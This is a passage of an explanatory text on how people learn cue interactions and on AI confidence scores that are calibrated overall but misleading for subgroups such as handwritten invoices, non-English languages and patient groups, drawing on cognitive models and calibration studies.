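A learner could also judge a new case by its resemblance to remembered ones. The best-known model of this kind is ALCOVE, published by John Kruschke in 1992 and described by Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues (1994), in *Comparing models of rule-based classification learning*. It stores each training case and computes how similar the current case is to each of them:

similarity = exp(−c × Σ attention × difference)

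The sum runs over the cues, and c sets how fast similarity falls with distance. A cue that gets no attention has no effect on similarity. ALCOVE uses prediction errors to adjust both the attention given to each cue and the strength of the link between each stored case and each outcome.

A simplified version shows what attention does. Suppose a high-confidence answer reminds a user only of other high-confidence answers, and a remembered case of the other type counts t times as much as one of the same type. The user's estimate for a high-confidence type B answer is then

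(.5 + .9t) / (1 + t)

If the user pays no attention to type, t is 1 and the estimate is .70, the same as for an additive learner. When t is .5 the estimate drops to .63, and when t is .1 it drops to .54. The user therefore needs no separate unit for the interaction, but does need to attend to type, even though type alone doesn't predict whether the AI is right. ALCOVE can learn to attend to type because doing so reduces its errors.

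RASHNL, a later model by Kruschke and Johansen, extends ALCOVE. Attention in RASHNL has limited capacity and shifts rapidly within a trial, and the model learns which shifts help. Some cues can also be more noticeable than others.

### Trying one source of information at a time

In 1973, Castellan and Edgell proposed a different mechanism, a hypothesis-generation model in which a person uses only one source of information on each trial. In the four-cell example, the possible sources are the AI's overall accuracy, its confidence, the case type, and the combination of confidence and type. The person generates an expectation about whether each source will lead to a correct answer, and repeats this for all the sources until exactly one is expected to. The person then looks at that source and chooses a response in the same way, generating expectations about both responses until only one is expected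 to be correct.

Castellan and Edgell never specified how these expectations change from trial to trial, but they did specify that the expectations end up at the values that would result from optimal use of the information. The model's published predictions follow if the probability of expecting a source to work equals the best accuracy that source allows. The best accuracy is .5 when the source is overall accuracy or type, and .7 when it is confidence or the combination. The combination allows 90% on type A and 50% on type B.

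The chance that a source with probability p is the only promising one is proportional to p/(1 − p). The person therefore uses confidence on 35% of cases, the combination on another 35%, and each of the other two sources on 15%. The person says "correct" 84% of the time when the source used points to "correct" with probability .7, and 99% of the time when that probability is .9. As a result, the person calls high-confidence answers correct on 79% of type A cases and 62% of type B cases. The utilization weights are .21 for confidence and .09 for the interaction.

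In this model, people can fully know how reliable each source is and still underuse the interaction, because they often consult something simpler. More trials or a better memory would not change that.

### Two models and the configural indicator

Edgell and colleagues tested the hypothesis model and RASHNL with their first flu experiment, in which the size of a figure showed whether to go by its colour or its shape. The table compares the students' average weights with the models' predictions. The two numbers for students in the simpler conditions are for size modifying colour and size modifying shape.

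| | Cue weight, indicator | Cue weight, simpler conditions | Interaction weight, indicator | Interaction weight, simpler conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | .16 | .21 and .11 | .11 | .04 and .07 |
| Hypothesis model | .18 | .21 | .12 | .09 |
| RASHNL, cues equally noticeable | .12 | .14 | .11 | .11 |

The hypothesis model, with no parameters fitted to the students' data, predicted that students would use the interaction more when there was an indicator. In the indicator condition, the full pattern of three features allows 90% accuracy, compared with 70% for any smaller set of features, so the model predicts that a person will use it on about 40% of trials. In the simpler conditions, the full pattern is no better than the one valid cue. The model therefore supports the explanation that the indicator helped because using it improved accuracy.

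RASHNL predicted no difference. With the three features set to be equally noticeable, Edgell and colleagues found no values of the other parameters that gave the interaction more weight in the indicator condition, though some gave it less. When the features could differ in noticeability, the model correctly gave the interaction more weight in that condition, but it no longer fitted earlier experiments in which people used the three features equally when only one was relevant. Parameter values that worked with one feature as the indicator also failed when another feature was the indicator.

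This counts against RASHNL, but there are reasons for caution. Stephen Edgell co-invented the hypothesis model, and the comparison covers average weights from one line of experiments. Treating the features as equally noticeable is also debatable, because the students used them so unevenly once more than one mattered.

The hypothesis model also fails seriously, because it makes the same predictions however the cues are displayed. It predicts interaction weights of .12 and .09 for written symptoms too, but the students' weights for those were .03 or less.

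### Six ways to sort eight figures

Tasks without randomness can separate the mechanisms more clearly. In 1961 Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins studied how hard it is to sort eight figures, made from three features with two values each, into two groups of four. There are only six types of grouping if those that differ only by swapping or relabelling features count as the same. The original data came from six people, so Nosofsky and colleagues repeated the study with 120 undergraduates, each of whom learned two of the six types. Students continued until they completed four consecutive sets of eight trials without an error, or reached 400 trials.

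| Type | What separates the two groups | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|
| I | One feature | .010 |
| II | A combination of two features, such as black squares and white triangles against white squares and black triangles | .032 |
| III | One feature sorts six figures, with two exceptions | .061 |
| IV | One feature sorts six figures, with two exceptions | .065 |
| V | One feature sorts six figures, with two exceptions | .075 |
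| VI | All three features together | .143 |

The rates count students who had already finished as making no further errors. Types III, IV and V arrange their exceptions differently, but did not differ reliably in difficulty. The differences between type I, type II, types III–V as a group, and type VI were all statistically significant.

Type II is a pure interaction. Neither feature predicts the answer by itself, so an additive learner would stay at 50% correct however long it practised. Yet people solved it in 85 trials on average, compared with 122 to 134 for types III to V, where a single feature gives the right answer for six of the eight figures.

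A network with units for all combinations also fails to reproduce this result. It learns type III faster than type II, because three pairs of features reliably signal each group in type III and only two do in type II. People may do better on type II because they can ignore the third feature completely. ALCOVE does this by shifting attention to the relevant features, and it accounted for 95.5% of the variance in the learning curves, compared with 84.5% to 87.5% for the other three models. When Nosofsky and colleagues switched off its attention learning, it accounted for 85.3% and learned type II more slowly than types III and IV.

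When the combination network could attend to whole features and pairs of features, it learned type II slightly faster than type III, but the advantage was still too small. The network used every informative single feature and every informative pair at once, while people may concentrate on a smaller set.

A task in which a score's meaning reverses between two kinds of case is a noisy version of type II. The four-cell example is closer to types III to V, since confidence alone gives a partly useful answer. The comparison is limited because feedback in the sorting task was perfectly consistent. Students failed to reach the criterion in only 6 of 240 attempts, whereas students in the flu study still underused interactions after 400 trials of probabilistic feedback. Nosofsky and colleagues left open whether the same models would do best with less well-defined categories.

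### When the parts and the whole disagree

Other experiments use problems that a learner cannot solve by adding up cues. In negative patterning, cues A and B each lead to an outcome alone, but not together. Glautier, Menneer and colleagues show why adding fails in *Flexible Configural Learning of Non-Linear Discriminations and Detection of Stimulus Compounds*. If A and B have weights α and β, both must be positive. But for the pair to produce a weaker response than A alone, α + β must be less than α, which would make β negative. Adding a unit for the pair resolves this contradiction if its weight, χ, is below both −α and −β.

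In the biconditional problem, AB and CD lead to the outcome while BC and DA do not. Each cue leads to the outcome half the time, so only the pairs predict it. Melchers and colleagues review ample evidence that people can solve both problems, in conditioning and in judgments of cause and effect. This rules out purely additive learning as a general account of how people learn, though they may still learn additively where that works well enough.

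People's earlier learning affects which approach they take. Melchers and colleagues describe an experiment by Williams and Braker in which participants worked out how lamps related to whether a machine was working. Some first practised on a problem they could solve lamp by lamp, and others on one that required attention to combinations. Everyone then learned that the machine worked when lamps A and X were lit, but not when B and X were. When asked about A and B separately, the first group expected the machine to work more often with A. The second group guessed, as if they had learned only about the pairs.

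Experience with combinations can also make later interactions easier to learn. In a conditioning study that measured skin responses, people who had first practised a configural problem learned negative patterning well, while those who had practised an additive problem struggled. Glautier and colleagues found a similar benefit in a prediction task with new symbols. They included pairs that led to the outcome although neither symbol did alone, so that people could not pass the test by counting symbols.

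This transfer is hard to explain with a network that just has a unit for each combination, because new symbols activate new, untrained units. Glautier and colleagues thought practice might make combinations easier to perceive, and tested this by flashing pairs of symbols on a screen for less than a tenth of a second. They found no sign of it, and concluded that the change happens later than one or two seconds after the symbols appear. The transfer suggests that practice with one AI system whose confidence fails on certain cases could help users look for such cases in another, and that long experience with uniformly reliable scores could hinder them. Both are inferences from much simpler tasks.

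People can also attribute a surprise to a combination and leave their beliefs about its parts largely intact. Brudan, Eisenbarth and Glautier (2025), in *Super and deepened-extinction in human predictive learning*, had 207 students predict how an imaginary creature would react to foods. After the students had learned that certain foods produced a reaction, some saw two such foods together with no reaction. The expected reactions to the individual food later came back more strongly than after training on the food alone. An additive learner should instead quickly unlearn the reactions to both foods, because the large combined prediction produces a large error. Models with configural learning fitted the students' choices better than the additive version did. Similarly, a user who sees a confident answer fail on a type B case might revise only their view of confident type B answers and keep trusting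 the score elsewhere.

### Correlated symptoms and remembered cases

People can respond to a combination of cues without being able to say which mechanism they used. In four experiments published in 1982, Medin and his colleagues taught people about fictitious diseases through case histories in which some symptoms tended to go together. When people later chose which of two new patients was more likely to have the disease, they tended to prefer the one whose symptoms kept the pattern, even when that patient had fewer typical symptoms. Adding up the typical symptoms would have favored the other patient. Units for pairs and memory for whole cases both explain this result, so it is evidence that people learn configurally but does not show how they do it.

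The evidence that people rely on remembered cases is clearer when they judge a quantity. In *Building Memory Representations for Exemplar-Based Judgment* (Stillesjö, Nyberg and Karlsson Wirebring, 2019), 27 people judged the toxicity of imaginary insects from four body features, such as whether the legs were long or short. The features' effects on toxicity multiplied, so changing one feature made more difference when the others already indicated high toxicity. Earlier studies had found that people tend to rely on remembered cases when a simple additive rule does not work. At the final test, a model based on remembered cases fitted the judgments of all but one participant better than an additive rule did.

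The case-memory and additive-rule models also make different predictions about insects people have not seen. Toxicity ranged from 2 to 18 in training, and one insect in the final test had a toxicity of 28. Someone who relies on remembered cases should judge old insects more accurately than new ones and cannot give estimates above 18, whereas someone who uses an additive rule can. However, only these two models were compared. Someone who had worked out that the effects multiply would not match the additive rule either, so a poor fit to that rule does not show that people relied on memory.

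### Separate rules for separate contexts

Finally, people may divide a problem into parts and learn a rule for each. In *Knowledge partitioning* (Lewandowsky and Kirsner, 2000), experts predicted how bush fires would spread. Fires tend to move with the wind and up slopes, and the experts made large errors when these two influences pointed in opposite directions. Their predictions also depended on whether they thought of the fire as one to be controlled or as a back-burn, which firefighters light to remove fuel from another fire's path. For identical physical conditions, they could predict opposite directions of spread.

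The label made no physical difference, but the split was understandable. Firefighters light back-burns in light winds, when the slope matters most, and often fight other fires in strong winds. The experts seem to have learned what usually mattered in each situation and applied it even where it did not fit.

*Knowledge partitioning in categorization* (Yang and Lewandowsky, 2004) found the same thing in people who learned an artificial task. An item's context did not predict its category, but it indicated which part of a complicated category boundary was relevant. Many participants used context to choose between separate strategies, and what they knew in one context did not affect their answers in the other. Four earlier experiments in *Context-Gated Knowledge Partitioning in Categorization* had given similar results. ALCOVE could not reproduce this behaviour, perhaps because it learns to ignore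 cues it does not need. Yang and Lewandowsky preferred a model that combines several specialised learners and chooses between them.

Partitioning makes the interaction in the four-cell example easy to learn. A learner who keeps separate rules for type A and type B can use additive error-driven learning within each. The rule for type A settles at .5 + .4 × confidence, and the rule for type B settles at .5 whatever the confidence. Like context in Yang and Lewandowsky's work, type shows which relation applies but does not predict whether the AI is right.

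The drawback of separate rules is that what a user learns about the AI's confidence on type A doesn't improve their judgment on type B, and they get little practice with rare types. People may also split their experience by something irrelevant. For example, a user could come to trust a score in one department's files and distrust the same score in another's, even though the AI is equally reliable in both.

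### A new case in the unreliable subgroup

Suppose type A is typed invoices and type B is handwritten ones. A user who has seen plenty of both gets a high-confidence answer about a handwritten invoice in an unfamiliar currency. If currency makes no difference, the answer is 50% likely to be correct. None of the experiments above tested such a user, so the following predictions are inferences from the mechanisms.

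| How the user learned | Response to the new answer |
|---|---|
| One cue at a time | Estimates .70, however much experience they have |
| Unit for confidence and type | Estimates .50 once the unit is fully trained |
| Memory for cases | Estimates between .50 and .70, depending on attention to handwriting |
| One source at a time | Calls the answer correct about 62% of the time |
| Separate rules | Estimates .50 if they apply the handwritten rule, or .90 if they apply the typed one |

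The unit for confidence and type works in any currency, but a unit that also included currency would have to be learned again for each new one. Memory is more vulnerable to irrelevant similarities. Suppose a handwritten invoice is in a currency the user has met before, but only on typed invoices. If differences in currency and in handwriting reduce similarity equally, typed invoices in that currency come to mind as readily as handwritten ones in other currencies. If t is again the effect of one difference, and the user has seen equal numbers of these two kinds of invoice, the estimate rises to .70, and the user loses the benefit of having learned about handwriting.

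Someone who consults one source at a time would accept an answer on one occasion and reject an equivalent one on another. Someone with separate rules would be consistent except when they misjudged which rule applied. For example, if they mistook a neatly handwritten invoice for a typed one, they would give it the 90% confidence that typed invoices deserve.

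## How AI confidence can be accurate on average and wrong for some groups of cases

A confidence score can match accuracy exactly over all cases and still be far off for some of them. Suppose an AI system reads invoices and shows 90% confidence on many of its answers. Four fifths of those answers concern typed invoices and are correct 97.5% of the time. The other fifth concern handwritten invoices and are correct only 60% of the time. Accuracy at a displayed 90% is then

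.8 × .975 + .2 × .60 = .78 + .12 = .90

The score is perfectly calibrated on average at this level, but it is 30 points too high for handwritten invoices and 7.5 points too low for typed ones.

In general, accuracy at a displayed confidence v is the average of the groups' accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the cases at that confidence:

P(correct | v) = Σ P(group | v) × P(correct | v, group)

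A group's share of the answers at one confidence level can differ a lot from its share of all cases. Handwritten invoices could be half of everything the system reads but only a fifth of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, because most of them get lower scores. The shares also differ between workplaces. In an office where handwritten invoices make up half of the 90% answers, the same AI is about 79% accurate at that level.

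Of every 100 answers the system gives with 90% confidence, ten are wrong, and eight of those ten are on handwritten invoices. The system could do even worse on one group and still be calibrated overall. If it made no mistakes on typed invoices, it could get half of the handwritten ones wrong and still be right 90% of the time. It could even get every case wrong in a group that made up a tenth of the total, provided it got all the others right.

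Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found a real case of this. They estimated the probability that each answer from Qwen3-8B, a small language model, was correct, and adjusted these scores to be calibrated within each topic. Among computer-security answers scored between 70% and 80%, the average score was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%. But accuracy was 50.0% when the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers and 90.6% when it did not, although the two groups' average scores were less than a percentage point apart. The groups are small (53 answers in the more accurate one and 34 in the other, inferred from the percentages), and they chose the case as an illustration. However, adjusting the scores for groups based on reasoning as well as topic reduced squared error by 4.5% to 15.0% on four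 sets of new questions, so the pattern is not limited to one topic.

Researchers call the error that remains after calibration "grouping loss". For squared error, it is the variance of the true probabilities around the calibrated score. In the invoice example it is at least .8 × .075² + .2 × .30² = .0225, and more if accuracy also varies among handwritten invoices. *Beyond calibration* (2022) found that some image classifiers have more grouping loss than calibration loss. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) found substantial grouping loss in language models, both for groups the researchers chose and for groups a decision tree picked out.

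### Calibration within groups

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, give a definition of calibration that applies to a single group. Let S be the group, and let Sᵥ be the cases in S that get the score v. Let p*ᵢ be the true probability that the AI is right on case i. The score is calibrated within S, to a tolerance α, if for every v

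| v − average of p*ᵢ over Sᵥ | ≤ α

A score is multicalibrated with respect to a list of groups, which can overlap, if it is calibrated within every group on the list. The full definition exempts a small fraction of each group, because some score values come up too rarely to check.

The guarantee covers only the groups on the list. Suppose the list for the invoice reader has four groups: typed, handwritten, domestic currency and foreign currency. Suppose also that the four combinations of writing and currency are equally common among invoices with a displayed confidence of 90%. Accuracy is 82% for typed domestic and handwritten foreign invoices, and 98% for typed foreign and handwritten domestic ones. Each listed group then averages 90%, but the score is off by 8 points for every combination. Detecting this error would require adding the combinations to the list.

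No score can be calibrated in advance on every possible group. One such group is the set of answers that turn out to be wrong, which can be identified only after the outcomes are known. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore require calibration only on groups that are large enough and that a simple computation could identify from the data about each case, such as cases that share a particular combination of four attributes.

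Some versions of the definition give small groups less protection. Fedorova and colleagues average the squared gap between score and accuracy over all score levels, and allow a group's average to be as large as α divided by the group's share of cases. When α is .001, the typical gap can be about 3 points over all cases, but about 32 points in a group that makes up 1% of cases.

### Calibrated but uninformative

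Suppose the maker of the invoice reader responds by having it show 60% on every handwritten invoice. The score is now calibrated within that group, but its AUROC there is .5 because right and wrong answers get the same number. The user knows that handwritten invoices need checking but can't tell from the score which ones are more likely to be wrong. A score that showed 80% on half of them and 40% on the other half, with accuracy matching the score in each half, would be equally well calibrated and more useful. A user with time to check only half the handwritten invoices could check those marked 40% and find 30 of every 40 errors, compared with 20 on average using the constant score.

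Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show how a lender with calibrated scores could still discriminate. A bank could score every member of a disadvantaged group at the group's average chance of repaying a loan. The scores would be accurate on average but would harm the members who were likely to repay. Requiring the scores to be calibrated for those members as a separate group would prevent this, if the bank's data could identify them.

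Some AI models almost always report the same confidence. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* tested older language models on 2,298 wrist X-rays of children. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a confidence of 90 on 99.4% of the images, and its average confidence was 90.0 whether it was right or wrong.

Studies usually measure calibration by the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. In the original invoice example, ECE at the 90% level is 0 overall, 7.5 points for typed invoices and 30 for handwritten ones. ECE can rise if a group differs in either b (overall trust) or w (what the score conveys). AUROC stays the same if only b differs, so researchers need at least both measures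 to tell the two cases apart.

### Languages

Tests in several languages give the clearest measurements because researchers can ask the same questions in each one. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026), Du, Nguyen and colleagues tested 25 models that give a probability for each of a fixed set of options, such as which tool to use or whether a request is harmful. In English, average confidence was within half a point of average accuracy. For each model, they found the lowest confidence threshold at which 95% of the English answers that met it were correct, then applied that threshold to 13 other languages. Some results, averaged over the models, are below.

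| Language | Change in accuracy from English (points) | Change in confidence (points) | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 | 93.8% |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 93.6% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 92.4% |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | 91.8% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% |
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% |

Confidence fell in every language, but over all 13 it fell only about half as much as accuracy. In Tamil, the share of accepted answers that were wrong doubled from 5% to 10%, partly because the same confidence score corresponds to lower accuracy in Tamil than in English. The score also became worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, with AUROC falling from .895 to .853 on the same questions. Restoring 95% accuracy among accepted answers required thresholds so high that only 60% of Tamil answers were accepted, compared with 85% in English.

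The effect of language depends on the model and the task. The eight models built on Qwen3.8 were on average 15.4 points less accurate in Tamil than in English, compared with 4.0 points for models built on Gemma 4. In Swahili, overconfidence grew by 11.6 points on safety questions, while on reasoning questions confidence fell about as much as accuracy. A user who has learned to distrust one system's confidence scores in Tamil might therefore be wrong to distrust another's.

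In *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues compared English with 14 other languages on human translations of MMLU, using eight families of fairly small models. Four of them show how differently calibration and discrimination can behave:

| Model | ECE, English / other languages (points) | AUROC, English / other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 4.6 / 23.1 | .80 / .64 |
| Aya | 20.7 / 26.8 | .75 / .68 |
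| Qwen3 | 12.1 / 13.7 | .82 / .73 |
| Olmo 3 | 28.7 / 27.2 | .65 / .56 |

All eight models had a lower AUROC outside English. For Qwen3 and Olmo 3, calibration differed little between English and the other languages, so checking calibration alone would have missed that confidence was clearly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones there.

Averaging over languages can also hide differences. Zhou and colleagues describe Llama 3 as underconfident outside English, but in Chinese its accuracy was 23% and its ECE was 42 points. Underconfidence alone could produce an ECE of at most 23 points, because confidence can't go below zero, so the model must have been overconfident on some Chinese answers. A user who raised every non-English score would make at least some of the Chinese scores worse.

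### Subjects and medical specialties

Accuracy and discrimination fell together in most of the language tests, but this doesn't always happen. In Cacioli's tests, confidence worked best on the applied questions, which the models also got wrong most often (average accuracy was 83%, compared with 92% in the humanities). Within models, accuracy in a subject group was unrelated to AUROC in that group (the correlation was .01). So a user can't infer from an AI's high accuracy on a subject that its confidence will distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

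Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5, on 100 exam questions in each of 20 medical specialties. Averaged over the six models, expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 4.1 points for skin to 14.1 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. GPT-5 had the highest accuracy (91.1%), but its average ECE of 6.3 points was slightly higher than the 6.0 of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was 88.6% accurate.

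Part of this threefold range is probably noise. If a perfectly calibrated model answered 100 questions, spread evenly over four confidence bins with accuracy near 90%, chance alone would give an ECE of about 5 points. The result for skin is compatible with perfect calibration, while the result for preventive medicine is harder to explain by chance. Boie and colleagues did not control for question difficulty or report AUROC, so their study shows that the same confidence corresponded to different accuracy in different specialties, but not whether confidence was worse at separating correct from incorrect answers in some of them.

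### Long tasks

An AI agent's confidence can be more accurate at some stages of a multi-step task than at others. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that agents halfway through long tasks stated an average confidence of 77%, but only 31% of the tasks succeeded. By the end, their average confidence had dropped to 65%, and expected calibration error (ECE) had fallen from 46 to 34 points. The agents were badly overconfident at both stages, and their early confidence was a weak predictor of which tasks would fail.

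*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) shows how differences between stages and tasks can make a confidence score look more informative than it is. Hathidara trained a small language-model agent to state, at each step, how likely it was to finish the task. When he pooled all steps, the AUROC of the agent's confidence was .68 for household tasks, .72 for text games and .85 for online shopping. But a formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output reached .79, .86 and .80. After he removed what those two features could explain, the AUROC of the agent's confidence was .63, .68 and .81. In live household tasks, the trained agent was better at telling which tasks it would fail than at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task.

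The same thing can happen with any groups, because a pooled AUROC also compares right answers in one group with wrong answers in another. In the earlier example of correlated cues, AUROC is .5 within each type but .625 for both types together. A pooled AUROC can also hide a failure in one group. Cacioli found an AUROC of .71 for Gemini 2.5 Pro across all subjects, even though its confidence distinguished right from wrong answers no better than chance in science.

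### Patients and hospitals

Medical classifiers usually give the risk of a disease or outcome, not the probability that their answer is correct. For these risk scores, AUROC measures how well the score separates patients with the condition from those without it. A risk score can also be less informative for some patients than for others, so users face a similar problem.

Moving a model to a new hospital can shift all its scores while leaving their order mostly intact. *A clinical-deep learning model for prolonged length of stay* describes a model that predicts which patients will stay in hospital unusually long after aortic surgery. At a second hospital, the model's estimates were far too low. The log-odds equation had an intercept (b) of 1.63 and a slope (w) of .86, with a 95% interval for the slope of .63 to 1.09. With the slope set to 1, a displayed risk of 20% corresponded to a true risk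 of about 56%. This is mainly a shift in overall trust, although the interval is also consistent with some loss of information.

A skin-cancer model shows a similar pattern across age groups. In *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025) tested the winner of a 2020 competition on 10,982 images. The model separated melanomas from harmless spots about equally well in people under 50 (AUROC .942) and older people (.951). But a calibration test showed that its risk estimates were wrong for some patients, mostly too high, and age was the patient characteristic most closely tied to the errors. The test can detect deviations of any size but did not measure them in percentage points, so the practical difference may be small.

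The score itself can also be less informative for some groups. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports AUROC by age for chest X-ray classification. In the CheXpert collection, it was .60 for patients under 40, .88 for those aged 40 to 64 and .75 for older patients. In the ChestX-ray14 collection, it was .85 for patients under 40 and lowest, at .61, for the oldest patients. A clinician who learned from CheXpert cases to distrust scores for young patients would distrust the wrong age group in ChestX-ray14.

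Sometimes the error differs only slightly between groups, and some comparisons show no clear difference. *Developing a new albuminuria-free risk prediction equation for kidney failure* describes an equation with no systematic error overall. As in the invoice example, it underestimated risk for patients who had had a certain urine test and overestimated it for those who had not, but the differences were small. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026), a chest X-ray model was overconfident about enlarged hearts, but to much the same degree for images from different X-ray machines. *An artificial intelligence model to detect abnormal ejection fraction* reports that a heart-function model's calibration remained stable at a second institution, although that result is for the institution as a whole.

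### Why failing groups go unmeasured

Measuring accuracy within a group requires cases with known correct answers and a record of which group each case belongs to. Fedorova and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that it needs representative labelled data. They suggest that another language model could label answers where human labels are missing, but warn that its labels may not match human judgments.

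Testing with machine translations, which are cheaper than human ones, can also hide the problem. Du and colleagues gave their models the same reading questions translated by humans and by a language model. In Tamil, accuracy was 15.3 points below English with the human translations but only 6.2 points below with the machine translations. A company that translated its English test set by machine could greatly overestimate its system's accuracy in Tamil.

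Errors in data processing can make differences appear where none exist. In the first version of his study, Cacioli reported that the confidence of OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B barely separated right from wrong answers, with an AUROC of .53. His software had filled in a confidence of 50 for 980 of the model's 1,500 answers because it could not find a number in them. Without those answers, the AUROC was .80.

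Many groups are too small to measure even when the labels exist. The second set of skin images that Dominique and colleagues used records skin tone on a six-point scale from light to dark. Of its 603 images, 22 showed type IV skin, including three melanomas, and none showed the two darkest types. High accuracy adds to the problem, because measuring discrimination requires enough wrong answers. Half of Cacioli's combinations of model and subject group had 20 errors or fewer. In *Time-Dynamic AI Models to Predict Quality of Life*, the AUROC for nausea among breast cancer patients with less education was .47, but the 95% interval ran from .31 to .63, so the score could have been anything from misleading to moderately informative.

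A bound proved by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues shows what drives the amount of data needed. Their algorithm learns a multicalibrated score from a number of labelled cases that grows no faster than

log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5)

where γ is the share of cases in the smallest group. Adding groups to the list costs little, since only the logarithm of their number matters. Halving the size of the smallest group multiplies the bound by about 2.8, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 45. These are worst-case guarantees, and in practice fewer cases may be enough.

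Even with enough data, a study may report only averages. *External validation and adaptation of the Computational Barthel Index Tool* checked how well a model of nursing-home residents' abilities discriminated within groups defined by age, sex, ethnicity and cancer type, but checked calibration only for the whole population. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) warns that pooling all questions lets easy subjects dominate the result and hide poor calibration in harder ones. It therefore gives each subject equal weight in the average. This gives the harder subjects more influence, but errors in opposite directions within a subject can still cancel.

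Finally, researchers may not have thought of the group. Fedorova and colleagues found theirs only because they looked at how the model had reasoned as well as what the question was about. Researchers can search for groups automatically, but a wide search will turn up some that did badly by chance. To guard against this, Dominique and colleagues used a calibration test that learns to predict the score's errors from one part of the data and tests those predictions on another.

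Such a search can use only what the data describe. If an invoice database does not record whether each invoice was handwritten, an auditor may never find the 60% group unless the scanned images reveal it. A clerk handling the invoices can see the handwriting but may need to see many errors before connecting it with misleading scores. By contrast, users who see only the answer and its score cannot tell which cases belong to the group that Fedorova and colleagues found.

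## What people learn about an AI's confidence score

People can learn within minutes that an AI's confidence scores are too high or too low, at least when the scores are off in the same way on every case. Li and Steyvers tested this with 200 people recruited online. On each of 50 trials, a participant watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw which colour the AI had picked as more numerous and its confidence score, rounded to the nearest 10%. The participant judged whether the AI was correct and got immediate feedback. The two colours always had equal numbers of dots, so the score was the only useful cue.

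Li and Steyvers randomly assigned each participant to one of four relations between the AI's confidence and its correctness. The AI was right half the time for every participant. The table gives the midpoint of the range of confidence scores for right and wrong answers, and how often participants judged the AI correctly at the start and end.

| Condition | Typical score, right / wrong answers | Accuracy, trials 1–10 | Accuracy, trials 41–50 |
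|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% / 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% / 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% / 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% / 73% | 42% | 69% |

In the overconfident condition, participants at first accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers. By the last ten trials they accepted 19% of the wrong answers and 92% of the right ones.

The scores in this experiment were far more informative than most real ones. Someone who knew the best cut-off could have judged 97% of answers correctly, and the AUROC implied by the score distributions is above .99, well above GPT-5.4's even on applied questions. Even the standard scores did not match the actual chance of being right, since the distributions imply that an answer shown at 60% was right about 96% of the time. With a typical AI system, high-confidence answers are wrong more often and low-confidence answers are right more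 often, so people would learn less from each outcome and learning would probably take longer.

### Updating trust and sensitivity

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with the log-odds equation from the first section, in which b is baseline trust and w is sensitivity to confidence. Let c be the displayed confidence, v the accuracy the person expects at that confidence, and g the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong). After each answer the two beliefs change by

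Δb = α_b × (g − v)

Δw = α_w × (g − v) × logit(c)

This is error-driven learning with two inputs, a constant and the log-odds of the score. The learning rates α_b and α_w each have one value after right answers and another after wrong ones.

Before any feedback, participants expected an answer shown at 50% confidence to be right about 65% of the time. Someone in the overconfident condition who starts with b (overall trust) and w (responsiveness to the score) both at .6 would give an answer shown at 90% an 87% chance of being right. If the answer is wrong, the average learning rates in that condition (.46 for b and .05 for w) lower b by .40 and w by .10. If it is right, the rates are .29 and .55, which raise b by .04 and w by about .15. In this condition, confident errors therefore mainly reduced trust at every score, while confident correct answers mainly made people more responsive to the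 score. The opposite held in the underconfident condition, where b changed faster after right answers and w changed faster after wrong ones. An answer shown at 50% never changes w, because its log-odds are 0.

By the last trial, b had fallen to −1.9 in the overconfident condition and risen to 2.5 in the underconfident one, and w was between 2.7 and 2.9 in both. These values imply that participants switched from "wrong" to "correct" at a displayed confidence of about 66% in the overconfident condition and 29% in the underconfident one, close to the best cut-offs of 73% and 27%.

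The model assumes that people match probabilities, so the fitted w reflects how they choose as well as what they believe. Someone with the same beliefs who always chose the option they thought more likely would get a much higher w.

### When high confidence means wrong

Li and Steyvers counted participants as non-learners if they judged no more than 60% of the last 20 answers correctly. In the reversed condition, 44% of participants were non-learners, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other conditions.

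Learners and non-learners both began by expecting higher scores to mean higher accuracy. The learners ended with an average w of −2.15, which means they had come to expect higher scores to mean lower accuracy. The non-learners ended at .01, as if they found the score uninformative. After a wrong answer, learners updated w at a rate of .50 and non-learners at .015. After a right answer, the rates were .14 and .04. The two groups updated b at similar rates, so the non-learners had not simply ignored feedback. However, these rates come from the same responses that Li and Steyvers used to divide the groups, so they describe how the groups differed but don't show why.

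This reversal held on every trial, with immediate feedback and almost no noise. If a score's meaning were reversed for only one type of case, people would keep seeing the ordinary meaning hold in the other cases, so even more of them would probably miss the reversal. Li and Steyvers did not test this.

### Learning without being told the answer

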